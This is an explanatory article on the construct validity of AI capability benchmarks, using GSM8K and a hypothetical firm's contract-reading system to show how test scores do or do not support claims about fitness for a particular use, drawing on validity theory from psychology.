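# Construct validity of AI capability tests and what they show about fitness for a particular use

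## What a capability test measures and what validity means

A capability test, or benchmark, is a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for scoring the responses. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and to credit them with abilities such as reasoning or programming. Companies also cite the scores in product announcements, and the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help decide which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, as Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues note in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of about 100 critical studies.

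A tester cannot directly measure an ability such as reasoning. The tester has to pick questions that seem to call for reasoning, count the right answers and infer the ability from the score. Social scientists call a quantity that nobody can measure directly a construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the term to the capabilities of language models, the text-producing systems that most current benchmarks test.

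### One test taken apart

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, uses it as the worked example, and GSM8K is simple enough to show all the parts.

The construct is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and each item is a word problem. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints an item from the training portion in which a girl sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, and the system has to find the total. The reference answer is a short worked solution ending in 72. Scoring is by exact match on the final answer, so only 72 is marked correct, regardless of the working. The score is the percentage of items answered correctly.

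Somebody has to choose each part of a test. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 problems, each needing two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and set aside about 1,000 for testing. They estimated that fewer than 2% contained serious errors. They also let their models use a calculator, so that multiplication errors would not be mistaken for reasoning errors. Conditions like these can change a score substantially. When they trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it, a rough measure of size) to state the final answer without showing its working, it scored 5.2%, compared with 20.6% when it showed its working, on the same items and under the same scoring rule.

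In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues estimated, by what they called a naive extrapolation, that a model trained in the ordinary way on the GSM8K training problems would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%. Yet *TinyGSM* (2023) reported small models scoring above 80%. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on artificial problems in the GSM8K style, with solutions written by a larger model, and used a second model to pick the best of several attempts. The small models may have learned to reason in several steps, or they may have become very good at problems that look like GSM8K. Choosing between these explanations requires evidence beyond the score.

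### The evidence for reading a score as an ability

Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the named construct. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sorts the evidence for AI tests into several kinds, much as psychologists do for tests of people.

Content evidence shows whether a test's items cover the construct. GSM8K's problems stay within arithmetic and early algebra, so comparing them with a school syllabus that includes graphs and diagrams would show gaps. Convergent evidence is agreement with other measures of the same construct, as when systems that do well on GSM8K also do well on MATH or MathBench, two other mathematics tests. Discriminant evidence is weaker agreement with measures of something else. If GSM8K scores correlated as strongly with reading-test scores as with scores on other mathematics tests, the label "mathematical"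 would be in doubt. Criterion evidence shows that the score predicts an outcome outside the test, called the criterion. For a homework helper, the criterion might be the share of pupils' own questions it answers correctly.

Repeatability does not establish validity, because a test can return the same score every time and still miss much of its construct (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

### What can go wrong with the score

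Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), names two threats to construct validity and holds that every assessment suffers from both to some extent.

A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, a problem called construct underrepresentation. How serious this is depends on how the ability is named. GSM8K leaves out little of "solving grade-school word problems" but a great deal of "logical reasoning". Bean and colleagues ask for more clarity where readers treat success at the first as evidence of the second.

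A score may also depend on something other than the ability being tested, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This can lower scores. For example, a history exam written in difficult prose gives poor readers marks that are too low for what they know of history. In AI tests, the irrelevant factor is often formatting. Bean, Hafner and colleagues write in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that a model that is bad at producing JSON, a rigid data format that many tests require, could look incapable of a wide range of tasks it can do. About a fifth of the benchmarks in their review ask for this kind of structured output.

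Factors irrelevant to what a test is meant to measure can also raise scores. Messick's examples are unintended clues in a question's wording and a reading passage that some candidates already know well. Both problems have close parallels in AI testing.

A shortcut is a way of getting items right that does not use the tested ability and fails when the items change. For example, a system might multiply the first number by one and a half whenever a problem contains "half as many" and "altogether". It would correctly answer 72 to the clips problem, but it would get the answer wrong if the problem included a third month.

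Contamination occurs when a system's training data includes test items or their answers. A system trained on the clips problem may simply recall the answer, 72. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web, so contamination can happen unintentionally, and Bean and colleagues now regard it as "basically inevitable".

What counts as irrelevant difficulty depends on the claim the test is meant to support. Messick observes that a heavy reading load distorts a test of subject knowledge, but is relevant if the tester only wants to predict performance in a job that needs both reading and subject knowledge. Similarly, GSM8K's makers say that its difficulty lies partly in interpreting the questions. Someone who wants a system to handle customers' written queries about their bills has no reason to remove that difficulty, because the job also requires reading.

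### Passing the test and doing the job

Suppose that GSM8K is a sound measure of solving school word problems, that a system scores 95% without shortcuts or contamination, and that a school wants to use the system to tutor ten-year-olds. Tutoring requires that ability, but it also requires skills that no GSM8K item tests, such as finding the line where a child's working went wrong or handling an incomplete question typed in a hurry. GSM8K also scores only the final answer, while a tutor has to explain the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number by flawed reasoning. That might occasionally be acceptable in an accountant's assistant, but a tutor would be teaching the flawed reasoning to children.

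At 95% accuracy, a system that does twenty such calculations a day gets one wrong every day on average, assuming the day's work resembles the test. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a wrong figure could do and on whether anyone checks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), by Raji, Bender and colleagues, quotes a 2012 example from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff: 80% accuracy may be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a wild mushroom wants 99% or better. An average can also hide where the mistakes fall. Raji and colleagues cite commercial face-recognition products that worked less well for some groups of people than for others, a difference that a single overall figure doesn't show.

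A test can be sound and its top scorer can still be the wrong choice for a particular use. To address this, Messick adds a second kind of evidence to the general evidence about what a score means: specific evidence that the test is relevant to the purpose and useful in the setting. This second kind is harder to find in AI. *Measurement Without Validity* cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance and 30% covered human-centred factors.

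### From psychology to AI

Psychologists worked on these questions for decades before AI researchers took them up. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to settle what a test's developers should investigate before publishing it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two of its members, explains the committee's main innovation, construct validation. Older methods compared scores with a criterion or checked that the items fairly sampled a defined body of content. Construct validation was for cases where neither the criterion nor the content fully defines the quality the test is meant to measure.

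Their worked example is an imaginary test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much a student's palms sweat when he hears that he has failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 none.) The tester can use the scores to predict sweating without interpreting what they measure. But if the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, someone could object that it might measure academic ambition instead. The tester then finds that scores correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aim. These results make ambition an unlikely explanation. No single correlation is enough to establish that the test measures anxiety, and a different pattern of correlations would have led the tester to reject that interpretation.

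Messick later drew the separate kinds of validity together. In *Validity* (1987), a book-length report, and in a handbook chapter of 1989, he treated content and criterion studies as contributions to a single judgement about what scores mean, and he added the consequences of using the test to the things that judgement must weigh. The result was comprehensive and hard to apply. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, offered a more practical procedure: write out the steps from a response to a conclusion or decision, then check whether the evidence supports each one. More ambitious claims need more support, and support for an interpretation does not carry over to a use. (Theorists still dispute whether one word should cover both, with Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, among those who would separate them.)

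AI benchmarks have a different origin. According to Raji and colleagues, computer buyers in the 1960s ran standard programs on rival machines to decide which to purchase, and from the 1980s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests for speech recognition and machine translation. Those tests closely matched jobs that people wanted done. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of tasks on English text, came to be treated as measures of visual recognition or language understanding in general. In January 2021, after a model beat the human baseline on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, Microsoft called the result an important milestone toward general AI.

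Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can represent a general ability, because any dataset is finite and comes from somewhere in particular. They draw a comparison with a children's book in which Grover visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world, opens a last door marked "Everything Else", and finds himself outdoors. As evidence, they describe how people chose the contents of well-known datasets. GLUE's makers began with 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and dropped some because of licensing trouble or awkward formats. In a 2011 version of ImageNet, about 45% of the pictures came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India.

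A finite test can represent a much larger set of tasks if somebody has defined that set and sampled from it systematically, so finiteness alone proves less than Raji and colleagues suggest. GLUE and ImageNet lacked such a definition. Nobody has listed what understanding language consists of, so nobody can say whether nine tasks, or nine thousand, are a fair sample of it. This problem does not depend on how good the systems are, so it applies to today's models as it did to those of 2021. It supports Raji and colleagues' final recommendation to build benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks instead of expanding general ones.

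### What 445 benchmarks report about themselves

Raji and colleagues argued from two prominent cases, while Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, from 2018 to 2024 (2020 to 2024 for three of them). A keyword search for benchmarks of language models narrowed these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, then screened titles and abstracts and kept 522. In a check on 50 articles, it wrongly dropped one of the nine that the researchers would have kept. Finally, 29 expert reviewers examined the 522 by hand and accepted 445.

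One reviewer answered a long questionnaire about what each article's benchmark was meant to measure, how its makers chose the items and scored the responses, and what they claimed. A second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories. Two people independently reviewed 46 randomly chosen articles to check how much the answers depended on the reviewer.

They report agreement as a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If two reviewers agree on a proportion P of the articles and the question has k possible answers, kappa is (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k). Random picking would produce a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives 1. The mean kappa across 30 questions was 0.52, which is moderate. Kappa was lower for the questions behind the best-known results.

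| Finding of Bean and colleagues | Share | Reviewers agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% | 53.7% | 0.07 |
| Definition is contested (among articles that give one) | 47.8% | 48.8% | 0.32 |
| Authors offer evidence of validity | 53.4% | 53.7% | 0.31 |
| Authors use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% | not reported | not reported |

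Two experts agreed on whether an article defines its construct barely more often than chance would predict. The 78.2% figure is therefore uncertain, as is anything calculated from it, such as the inference that only about four in ten benchmarks rest on a definition most people accept. The figure for validity evidence is also uncertain, and it is generous because the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, including authors' suggestions that their design better captured what users want.

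The 16.0% figure is probably the most reliable of the four, because checking whether an article reports an error bar takes less judgement. Most of the articles gave readers no way to tell whether a small difference between scores could be due to chance. On 1,000 items, a score of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), so a system that leads another by one point may be ahead only because of which questions happened to be on the test.

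The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and those may be better or worse than the ones in the review.

The review recorded what authors wrote about their tests, not how well the tests work. Its results therefore don't support the conclusion that *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) draws from them, that the lack of evidence for validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless". A test can work well even if its authors never argued for its validity, and it can work badly even if they did. For example, GSM8K's makers published no analysis of the errors models make on it. Bean and colleagues still judge it a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, though they think contamination has probably inflated its scores over the years.

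## Stating the claim and the inferences it needs

A score of 90% is the result of running one system on one set of items. To judge whether that score supports using the system for a job, a tester has to turn it into a falsifiable claim about the job.

A hypothetical firm has 2,000 supplier contracts. Most renew for another year unless the firm gives notice in time, and the notice period appears somewhere in each contract. The firm wants an AI system to find it. A clerk will check each answer before it goes into a calendar that reminds buyers when to act. As evidence, the vendor offers the system's score of 90% on a public test of 500 questions about contract clauses.

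### From a score to a claim

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes any evaluation with five fields: the object evaluated, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The firm can fill these in once for the test and once for its own work.

| Field | The published test | The firm's use |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The vendor's model, version 3, with no other software | The vendor's product, built on version 4, which scans paper and searches for the clause, plus the clerk's check |
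| Population | Questions about single clauses from published English contracts | All supplier contracts in force, including scanned and amended ones |
| Conditions | The clause supplied with a fixed prompt | The whole contract, up to 80 pages, and two minutes of the clerk's time |
| Outcome | The answer matches the reference answer | The calendar holds the wrong notice period |
| Period | One run in March | The next twelve months, or until the vendor changes the product |

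The two columns differ in every row, although "reading contracts" would describe both. The firm also has to state the decision it is making and the error rate it can tolerate. Suppose it is deciding whether to stop paying a lawyer to read every contract, and it would accept ten wrong calendar entries in 2,000, or 0.5%.

Reynolds wants a rule to define which cases belong to the population, because a label such as "legal tasks" is too vague to check. In Reynolds's example, a group of employment lawyers in Ontario considers a research tool for requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice an employee is likely to be owed. A request qualifies only if it is in English, concerns Ontario law and gives the relevant dates and facts. With a rule like that, two people can agree on whether the claim covers a case before either knows how the system did on it.

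The wording of a claim matters because very different claims can fit the same score. Reynolds takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations can fit incompatible generalisations equally well. A score of 90% on the clause questions fits "finds notice periods in contracts", but it also fits "finds the notice period once somebody has found the clause" and even "copies whichever number stands before the word *days*". These three descriptions could predict the same answers on nearly every test item but different answers on an 80-page contract in which an amendment replaces the original period. Another 500 questions of the same kind might not show which description is right.

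### Kane's steps and their conditions

Kane calls the list of steps from a response to a decision the interpretation/use argument and the appraisal of it the validity argument, though the second name will do for the whole. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to his framework, names four steps:

- Scoring turns a response into a mark. This step fails if the reference answer is "three months" and the scoring rule rejects "3 months".
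- Generalisation takes the score as a reflection of performance in the test setting, beyond the particular items used.
- Extrapolation takes it as a reflection of performance in the real world, here on the firm's own contracts.
- Implications are the decisions that somebody bases on the score, such as dispensing with the lawyer.

Strong evidence for one step does not make up for weak evidence for another. A test with 5,000 clause questions would give the firm a more precise score, but no more reason to think the system can find the clause in a long document. The guide therefore recommends testing the most questionable assumptions first.

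Kane adds that more ambitious claims tend to be more useful but harder to support, so a tester cannot just make the safest claim. He also holds that rejecting a use does not necessarily discredit the interpretation behind it. If the arrangement with the clerk fails, the 90% may still be a fair measure of skill at answering questions about clauses.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this method to machine learning, in a paper that a philosophy of science journal accepted in revised form in August 2026. They summarise it in a schema:

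M(F) ∧ A → I

A measurement M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. The vendor's score provides only M. Anyone drawing a conclusion about the firm's contracts must supply and defend A. Freiesleben and Zezulka propose four steps: define the intended inference, list the conditions under which it would hold, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. The tester then repeats the steps with the narrower inference.

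#### Generalisation

The calculation starts from the empirical error, which is the average penalty on the items used. For a system f and a test of n items, where xᵢ is the i-th input and yᵢ its reference answer,

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ is the scoring rule written as a penalty. Under exact match, ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The vendor's system got 50 of 500 items wrong, so its empirical error is 0.10.

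The expected error is the average penalty over everything the same source of items could produce:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Nobody can observe this quantity directly, so testers estimate it from the empirical error. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify the estimate. There must be enough test items, they must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and they must be independent of the system, which rules out training on them.

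With 500 independent items, the 95% interval for the expected error runs from about 7.4% to 12.6%. Suppose instead that the test has five questions on each of 100 contracts. One confusing contract could then cause several errors. If errors on the same contract correlate at 0.5, the variance triples (1 + 4 × 0.5), and the interval widens to roughly 5.4% to 14.6%.

Freiesleben and Zezulka present the conditions as sufficient, and weaker ones may be enough. For example, a tester can tolerate some dependence between system and test by accepting wider error bounds or collecting more items. Their formula also assumes that each reference answer is correct, and their list of inferences has no separate step for scoring. A tester who follows them should add Kane's scoring inference, because otherwise mistakes in the answer key will distort the system's measured error rate.

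#### From the benchmark to the task and the decision

Freiesleben and Zezulka use "extrapolation" more narrowly, to mean an inference from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks. The inference holds if performance stays similar across related problems and kinds of data, and if scores under one metric are informative about scores under others.

Conceptualisation is the inference from benchmarks to the task itself. The items must capture the essentials of the task, the data must represent the kinds of case it includes, and the metric must reflect what counts as success. Kane groups this inference with extrapolation, but Freiesleben and Zezulka separate the two because they have different targets. They also need different evidence. A tester can check extrapolation largely by running more tests, but has to argue for conceptualisation from an account of what the task involves.

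A decision adds three conditions, which Freiesleben and Zezulka take from Kane. The rule for acting on the score must reflect the costs and benefits of acting, it must be fair across the relevant subgroups, and it must not have bad systemic effects compared with other rules. (School tests can have such effects when teachers start to teach to them.)

### The contract claim in three strengths

| Form | Claim | Conditions added |
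|---|---|---|
| Weak | Version 3 would answer about 90% of further questions of this kind correctly. | Sound scoring; items independent of the system and of each other; enough items |
| Medium | The vendor's product finds the right notice period in at least 90% of the firm's supplier contracts. | Similar performance on the firm's documents; items that capture the whole task; a metric that reflects success; no loss of accuracy between model and product |
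| Strong | With the clerk checking, at most 0.5% of calendar entries will be wrong, so the firm can stop paying the lawyer. | A high enough catch rate by the clerk; a rule that reflects the firm's costs; fairness; no bad systemic effects |

The medium claim already has a problem with conceptualisation. The test supplies the clause that the product has to find, so the items leave out part of the task. The object also changes, from version 3 to a product built on version 4. Freiesleben and Zezulka list no step from one model to another, so this inference needs its own support. The change of object is easy to overlook without Reynolds's "object" field.

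To support the strong claim, the firm needs to know what share of the product's errors the clerk catches. If the product is wrong on a share e of contracts and the clerk catches a share c of those errors, the share of wrong calendar entries is e × (1 − c), assuming the clerk never changes a right answer to a wrong one. If e is 10%, the clerk has to catch 95% of the errors to meet the 0.5% limit. The vendor's score provides no evidence about whether a clerk with two minutes per contract can do that.

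The test's exact-match scoring also gives the same penalty to errors that harm the firm by different amounts. If the calendar shows 30 days where the contract requires 90, the firm misses the deadline and pays for another year. If it shows 90 where the contract requires 30, a buyer has to decide two months early, which usually does little harm. The errors could also fall mostly on small suppliers with unusual paperwork, which would raise a fairness concern. A possible systemic effect is that buyers who trust the calendar stop keeping their own records of deadlines.

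Now suppose that the firm runs the product on 200 of its own contracts. Of 150 contracts without amendments, it gets 6 wrong (4%). Of 50 amended ones, it gets 15 wrong (30%). The overall error rate is 10.5%, close to the vendor's figure, but the difference between the two groups is more useful, because the firm can narrow its claim to unamended contracts and have the lawyer keep reading the rest. At an error rate of 4%, the clerk needs to catch 87.5% of the errors instead of 95%. With only 6 errors in 150 contracts, though, the 4% estimate is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 2% to 8.5%, and at the upper end the clerk would again need to catch about 94% of the errors.

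Another way to narrow a claim is to drop the error rate and keep only the ranking of systems, as Freiesleben and Zezulka do for the image benchmark ImageNet. A ranking might help the firm choose between two vendors, but it can't show that either one meets the 0.5% limit.

Conclusions drawn from low scores also depend on further assumptions. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds, including school grades and household hardship, from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families since the children's birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best of 160 models reached 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for lay-offs. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that these scores support the conclusion that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if the models were diverse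 enough and the data plentiful enough to come close to the best possible prediction, and if the survey measured the features that matter.

Both conditions are doubtful. The survey recorded 12,942 features, about three for every family, which makes it hard for a model to learn which ones matter. Later interviews with 40 of the families revealed influences the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong social network outside her immediate family, which explained her unexpectedly good grades. Another study, of people in their forties, reached 0.53 on the same scale for hourly wages. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that researchers can predict many life outcomes better than chance, but that overall accuracy on the data usually available is very likely to be low.

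### Three accounts of validity

The firm's claim concerns notice periods and calendar entries, which anyone can look up. A vendor might claim more, for example that its model is good at legal reasoning. Theorists of testing disagree about what would make a test a valid measure of such an ability.

#### A place in a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl argue that making clear what something is means setting out the laws in which it occurs. They call the interlocking system of laws a nomological network. The laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observable quantities, or constructs with other constructs, but at least some must involve observables. A test measures a construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

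Their example of how a network grows is temperature. People first noticed that some objects feel hotter than others. They then found that a column of mercury expands roughly in step with felt heat, that observers agree well on its reading, and that samples of the same material melt at nearly the same reading. Kinetic theory, which describes the motion of particles too small to see, later explained the expansion. By then touch, the original standard, had become a minor and unreliable indicator.

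On this account, people who use different networks mean different things by the same word. Cronbach and Meehl imagine one psychologist who uses "aggressiveness" for open assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness may convince the other that it does not. A user who rejects the test author's theory therefore has to validate the test again. The same would apply to a buyer who means something different by "legal reasoning" than the vendor does.

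#### A property of interpretations and uses

For Messick and Kane, validity applies to what people conclude from scores or do with them, so the clause test itself is neither valid nor invalid. The vendor's 90% may be good evidence for the weak claim but poor evidence for the strong one. This view doesn't require settling whether legal reasoning exists as a distinct thing inside a model, as long as the evidence supports the proposed conclusion.

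#### A construct that exists and causes the scores

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets this definition because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury. The vendor's claim meets it only if legal reasoning is a real attribute that models have in different amounts, and those differences cause the differences in their scores. Borsboom and colleagues think other theorists have confused what validity is with how people find out about it.

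### The case for the network, and the objections

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) compares the three accounts as foundations for testing large language models (LLMs) and prefers Cronbach and Meehl's.

Freiesleben objects to the causal account because nobody has made clear what it would mean for a language model to possess reasoning, as opposed to behaving in ways that resemble it. Defenders could appeal to interpretability research, which looks for the internal parts of a model that produce a given behaviour, but Freiesleben thinks this research has mostly explained narrow things, such as how a model represents Paris or the Golden Gate Bridge or how it adds numbers. Defenders could instead stop attributing abilities to models, but people would then lose a useful way to describe and predict what models do.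 Defenders could also equate an ability with the behaviour itself. The causal account would then fail, because doing well on one kind of task does not cause a model to do well on another.

Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane give a tester little help in working out what "reasoning" is. Kane accepts that conclusions about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network. Critics more often complain that the account covers too much, because it judges the consequences of testing together with the meaning of a score. Shepard (2016) replies that Kane's method already makes this broad definition of validity workable, because it picks out the claims that most need investigating. That reduces the workload but doesn't address Freiesleben's objection.

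Freiesleben proposes that researchers supply that definition by drawing up the network before they write any items. The example is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task and compute a reasoning score as a weighted average of the task scores. They would then check across many models whether that score rises with working memory, as the theory predicts, and whether it is unrelated to emotional intelligence.

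Borsboom and colleagues, who criticise the network account, doubt that such a project can succeed. They argue that a position in a network identifies few if any psychological terms unambiguously, and that no correlation, however large, is enough to establish validity. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, supports Cronbach and Meehl's programme but observes that few psychologists have followed it, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

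Freiesleben answers that networks are easier to build for language models than for people, because a researcher can run one model on as many tests as needed, while a psychologist can't easily get the same volunteers to sit dozens. And if abilities do cause scores, they should also produce systematic correlations, so coherence with the network is at least a necessary condition.

That makes the correlations easy to collect, but researchers still need a theory to predict them, and the available theory describes people. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models do extremely well on reasoning and very badly on working memory, which the human theory would not predict. Either the benchmarks are poor or the theory does not fit language models, and researchers can't tell which from the mismatch alone. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, which is sensible for now because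 benchmark makers are only beginning to validate their tests rigorously. But a researcher who always blamed the benchmark would never find out if abilities are organised differently in language models than in people, which Freiesleben accepts is possible.

### When the choice matters

Reynolds replies that Freiesleben's objection does not apply to a claim about use. Such a claim sets out a series of inferences about observable results, without defining reasoning or attributing it to a model. Testers can check each inference whether the claim about reasoning is supported, rejected or left out. Even a well-supported claim about reasoning would not show that the ability persists when a developer connects the model to a database and a search tool, or that lawyers catch the errors that remain.

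Reynolds is right about the firm with the contracts. The firm can take a sample of the contracts, compare the calendar entries with them and count the mistakes. A theory of legal reasoning would not make the count more accurate.

The reply helps less when nobody can sample the work in advance. Cronbach and Meehl make this point about a counsellor who must forecast someone's behaviour in situations that no study has covered. The counsellor gains little from knowing that a test predicts how much a student's palms sweat at the news of a failed exam, and so relies on what psychologists know about anxiety in general. A company choosing one model for tasks its staff haven't thought of yet is in a similar position, as is a regulator judging a general-purpose model before its release. Both depend on claims about broad abilities, and Freiesleben's demand for a network is reasonable for such claims.

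Testers would also look for different evidence under each account. To test the vendor's claim about legal reasoning, a follower of Cronbach and Meehl would run many models on many tests and compare the correlations with those the theory predicts. A follower of Borsboom would look for the mechanism inside the model, alter it and see whether the score changed. A follower of Kane would find out what the buyer meant to do with the claim and test the weakest step in the argument for that use.

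Testers following these programmes can reach different verdicts on the same test. A pattern of correlations that matched the theory would satisfy the first tester. The second would still want proof of a cause, and the third might have learned nothing about wrong dates in the calendar. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat Borsboom's and Kane's accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's explaining what validity is and Kane's explaining how to establish it. Kane's method is the practical starting point for a buyer with a particular job in mind, who needs a network only if some step in the argument depends on a broad ability.

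## Choosing questions that represent the ability and the work

A test score supports conclusions about the kinds of case that the test items represent, and broader conclusions need other evidence. Content validity is the degree to which the items cover the ability or the work in question. Most of the effort to achieve it comes before anyone runs the test on a system.

### From the job to a list of items

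The tester starts by describing the job and breaking it into tasks. At the firm with 2,000 supplier contracts, a clerk who has looked up notice periods by hand might list five tasks: work out which documents make up the contract, find the clause, check whether an amendment replaces it, convert a phrase such as "one full quarter" into days, and recognise when the contract sets no notice period. The vendor's questions cover little more than reading a clause that somebody has already found.

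To represent a whole occupation, benchmark makers often start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists each occupation's tasks. It also describes work using 41 general activities that recur across occupations, such as getting information.

Next the tester decides what to leave out. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of omission. An omission is an evaluation gap if the task's instructions or the benchmark's own claim require something that the score doesn't check, and the tester then has to add the check or claim less. It is a scope boundary if only the wider job requires the missing item. In a grant-management task from GDPval, OpenAI's test of occupational work, sign-off and archiving fall outside the scope boundary. The score can be valid without them, but it doesn't show that a system can run a grants office.

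The tester then draws items for each part, and experts check the coverage. The experts need to see the list of parts as well as the items, because they can't spot a missing part by reviewing items one at a time. They should also judge how much of a part each item represents. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), a study of how workers rate AI output, used a language model to estimate what percentage of an O*NET task each test prompt covered. The model was told to discount prompts that only asked for a plan or a written procedure when the real task involves physical work.

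### Ways of drawing the items

Bean and colleagues recorded how the makers of 445 benchmarks selected items. Many used more than one method, so the shares in the third column add up to more than 100%.

| Method | What the firm might do | Used at all | Used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or stratified | Draw 200 contracts by lot, or 100 amended and 100 unamended ones | 17.1% | 7.0% (random) |
| Targeted | Pick contracts that contain each known difficulty | 55.2% | 17.5% |
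| Rule-based | Take every contract signed since 2020 | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| Convenience | Take whatever is already on the shared drive | 39.3% | 12.3% |

Random sampling requires a list of all the cases, and the score estimates the error rate over that whole list. Stratified sampling divides the list into groups and draws from each, so that the test includes enough cases of a rare but high-stakes kind. Targeted sampling is good for finding weaknesses, but the average score depends on how many difficult cases the tester chose to include. If the tester selects cases by a rule, the conclusion applies only to cases that satisfy the rule.

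Questions gathered by convenience sampling reflect the original collectors' purpose, which may have nothing to do with the new one. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that candidates sit without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built only from AIME questions would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which Bean and colleagues say language models struggle with. A model that can run code may handle them well, but the AIME questions wouldn't show that either.

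A selection rule can also unintentionally remove part of the work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, admit only tasks whose results can be checked by a program or scored unambiguously with a rubric. They reject "design an RPG game with monsters" but accept a task to reproduce an existing game in a particular editor, because they can compare the copy with the original. This rule makes scoring possible but favours work where somebody already knows what the result should look like. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, found similar effects in two other tests. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, but mainly ones that a judge can assess by eye, so it leans towards design and video. The makers of APEX-Agents, a test of banking, consulting and legal tasks, revised items to make them harder for models, and Brand and Burnham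 can't tell how far this moved the items away from ordinary work.

### How the sample affects the score

An overall score is an average over the mix of cases on the test. If a share w of the items belongs to each group and the system scores s on that group, the overall score is

S = Σ w × s

Suppose a second vendor tests its system on 350 questions about plain contracts and 150 about amended ones, a 70/30 mix. The system gets 95% of the plain ones right and 60% of the amended ones:

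0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%

The firm that wants to buy the system has mostly old contracts, and 70% of them have amendments. For its mix, the expected score is

0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 60% = 70.5%

The error rate nearly doubles, from 15.5% to 29.5%, although the system is the same. This correction works only if the firm's amended contracts are about as hard as the ones on the test, and it can't produce a score for kinds of contract missing from the test. The correction also makes the estimate less precise, because 70% of the weight now rests on 150 questions. If the questions are independent, the standard error rises from about 1.5 percentage points to 2.8. A tester who knows the mix in advance can avoid much of this loss by including more amended contracts in the test.

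The buyer also needs separate results for each group, but benchmark makers often publish only the total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing the response and mark for every item. It offers its own collection of more than 10 million such responses from 444 models as evidence that this is practical.

Even with the right mix, a different draw of items would give a somewhat different score. For 80% on 500 independent items, the standard error is

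√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 1.8 percentage points

and the 95% interval runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. As in the earlier example of five questions per contract, related items widen the interval, because each further question on a contract adds less information than a question on a new one. In general, the variance grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of questions per contract and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same contract. With ten questions on each of 50 contracts and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The standard error becomes 3.4 points and the interval widens to about 73.3% to 86.7%, which is what 135 independent questions would give. If the errors on each contract were perfectly correlated, the 500 questions would be worth 50.

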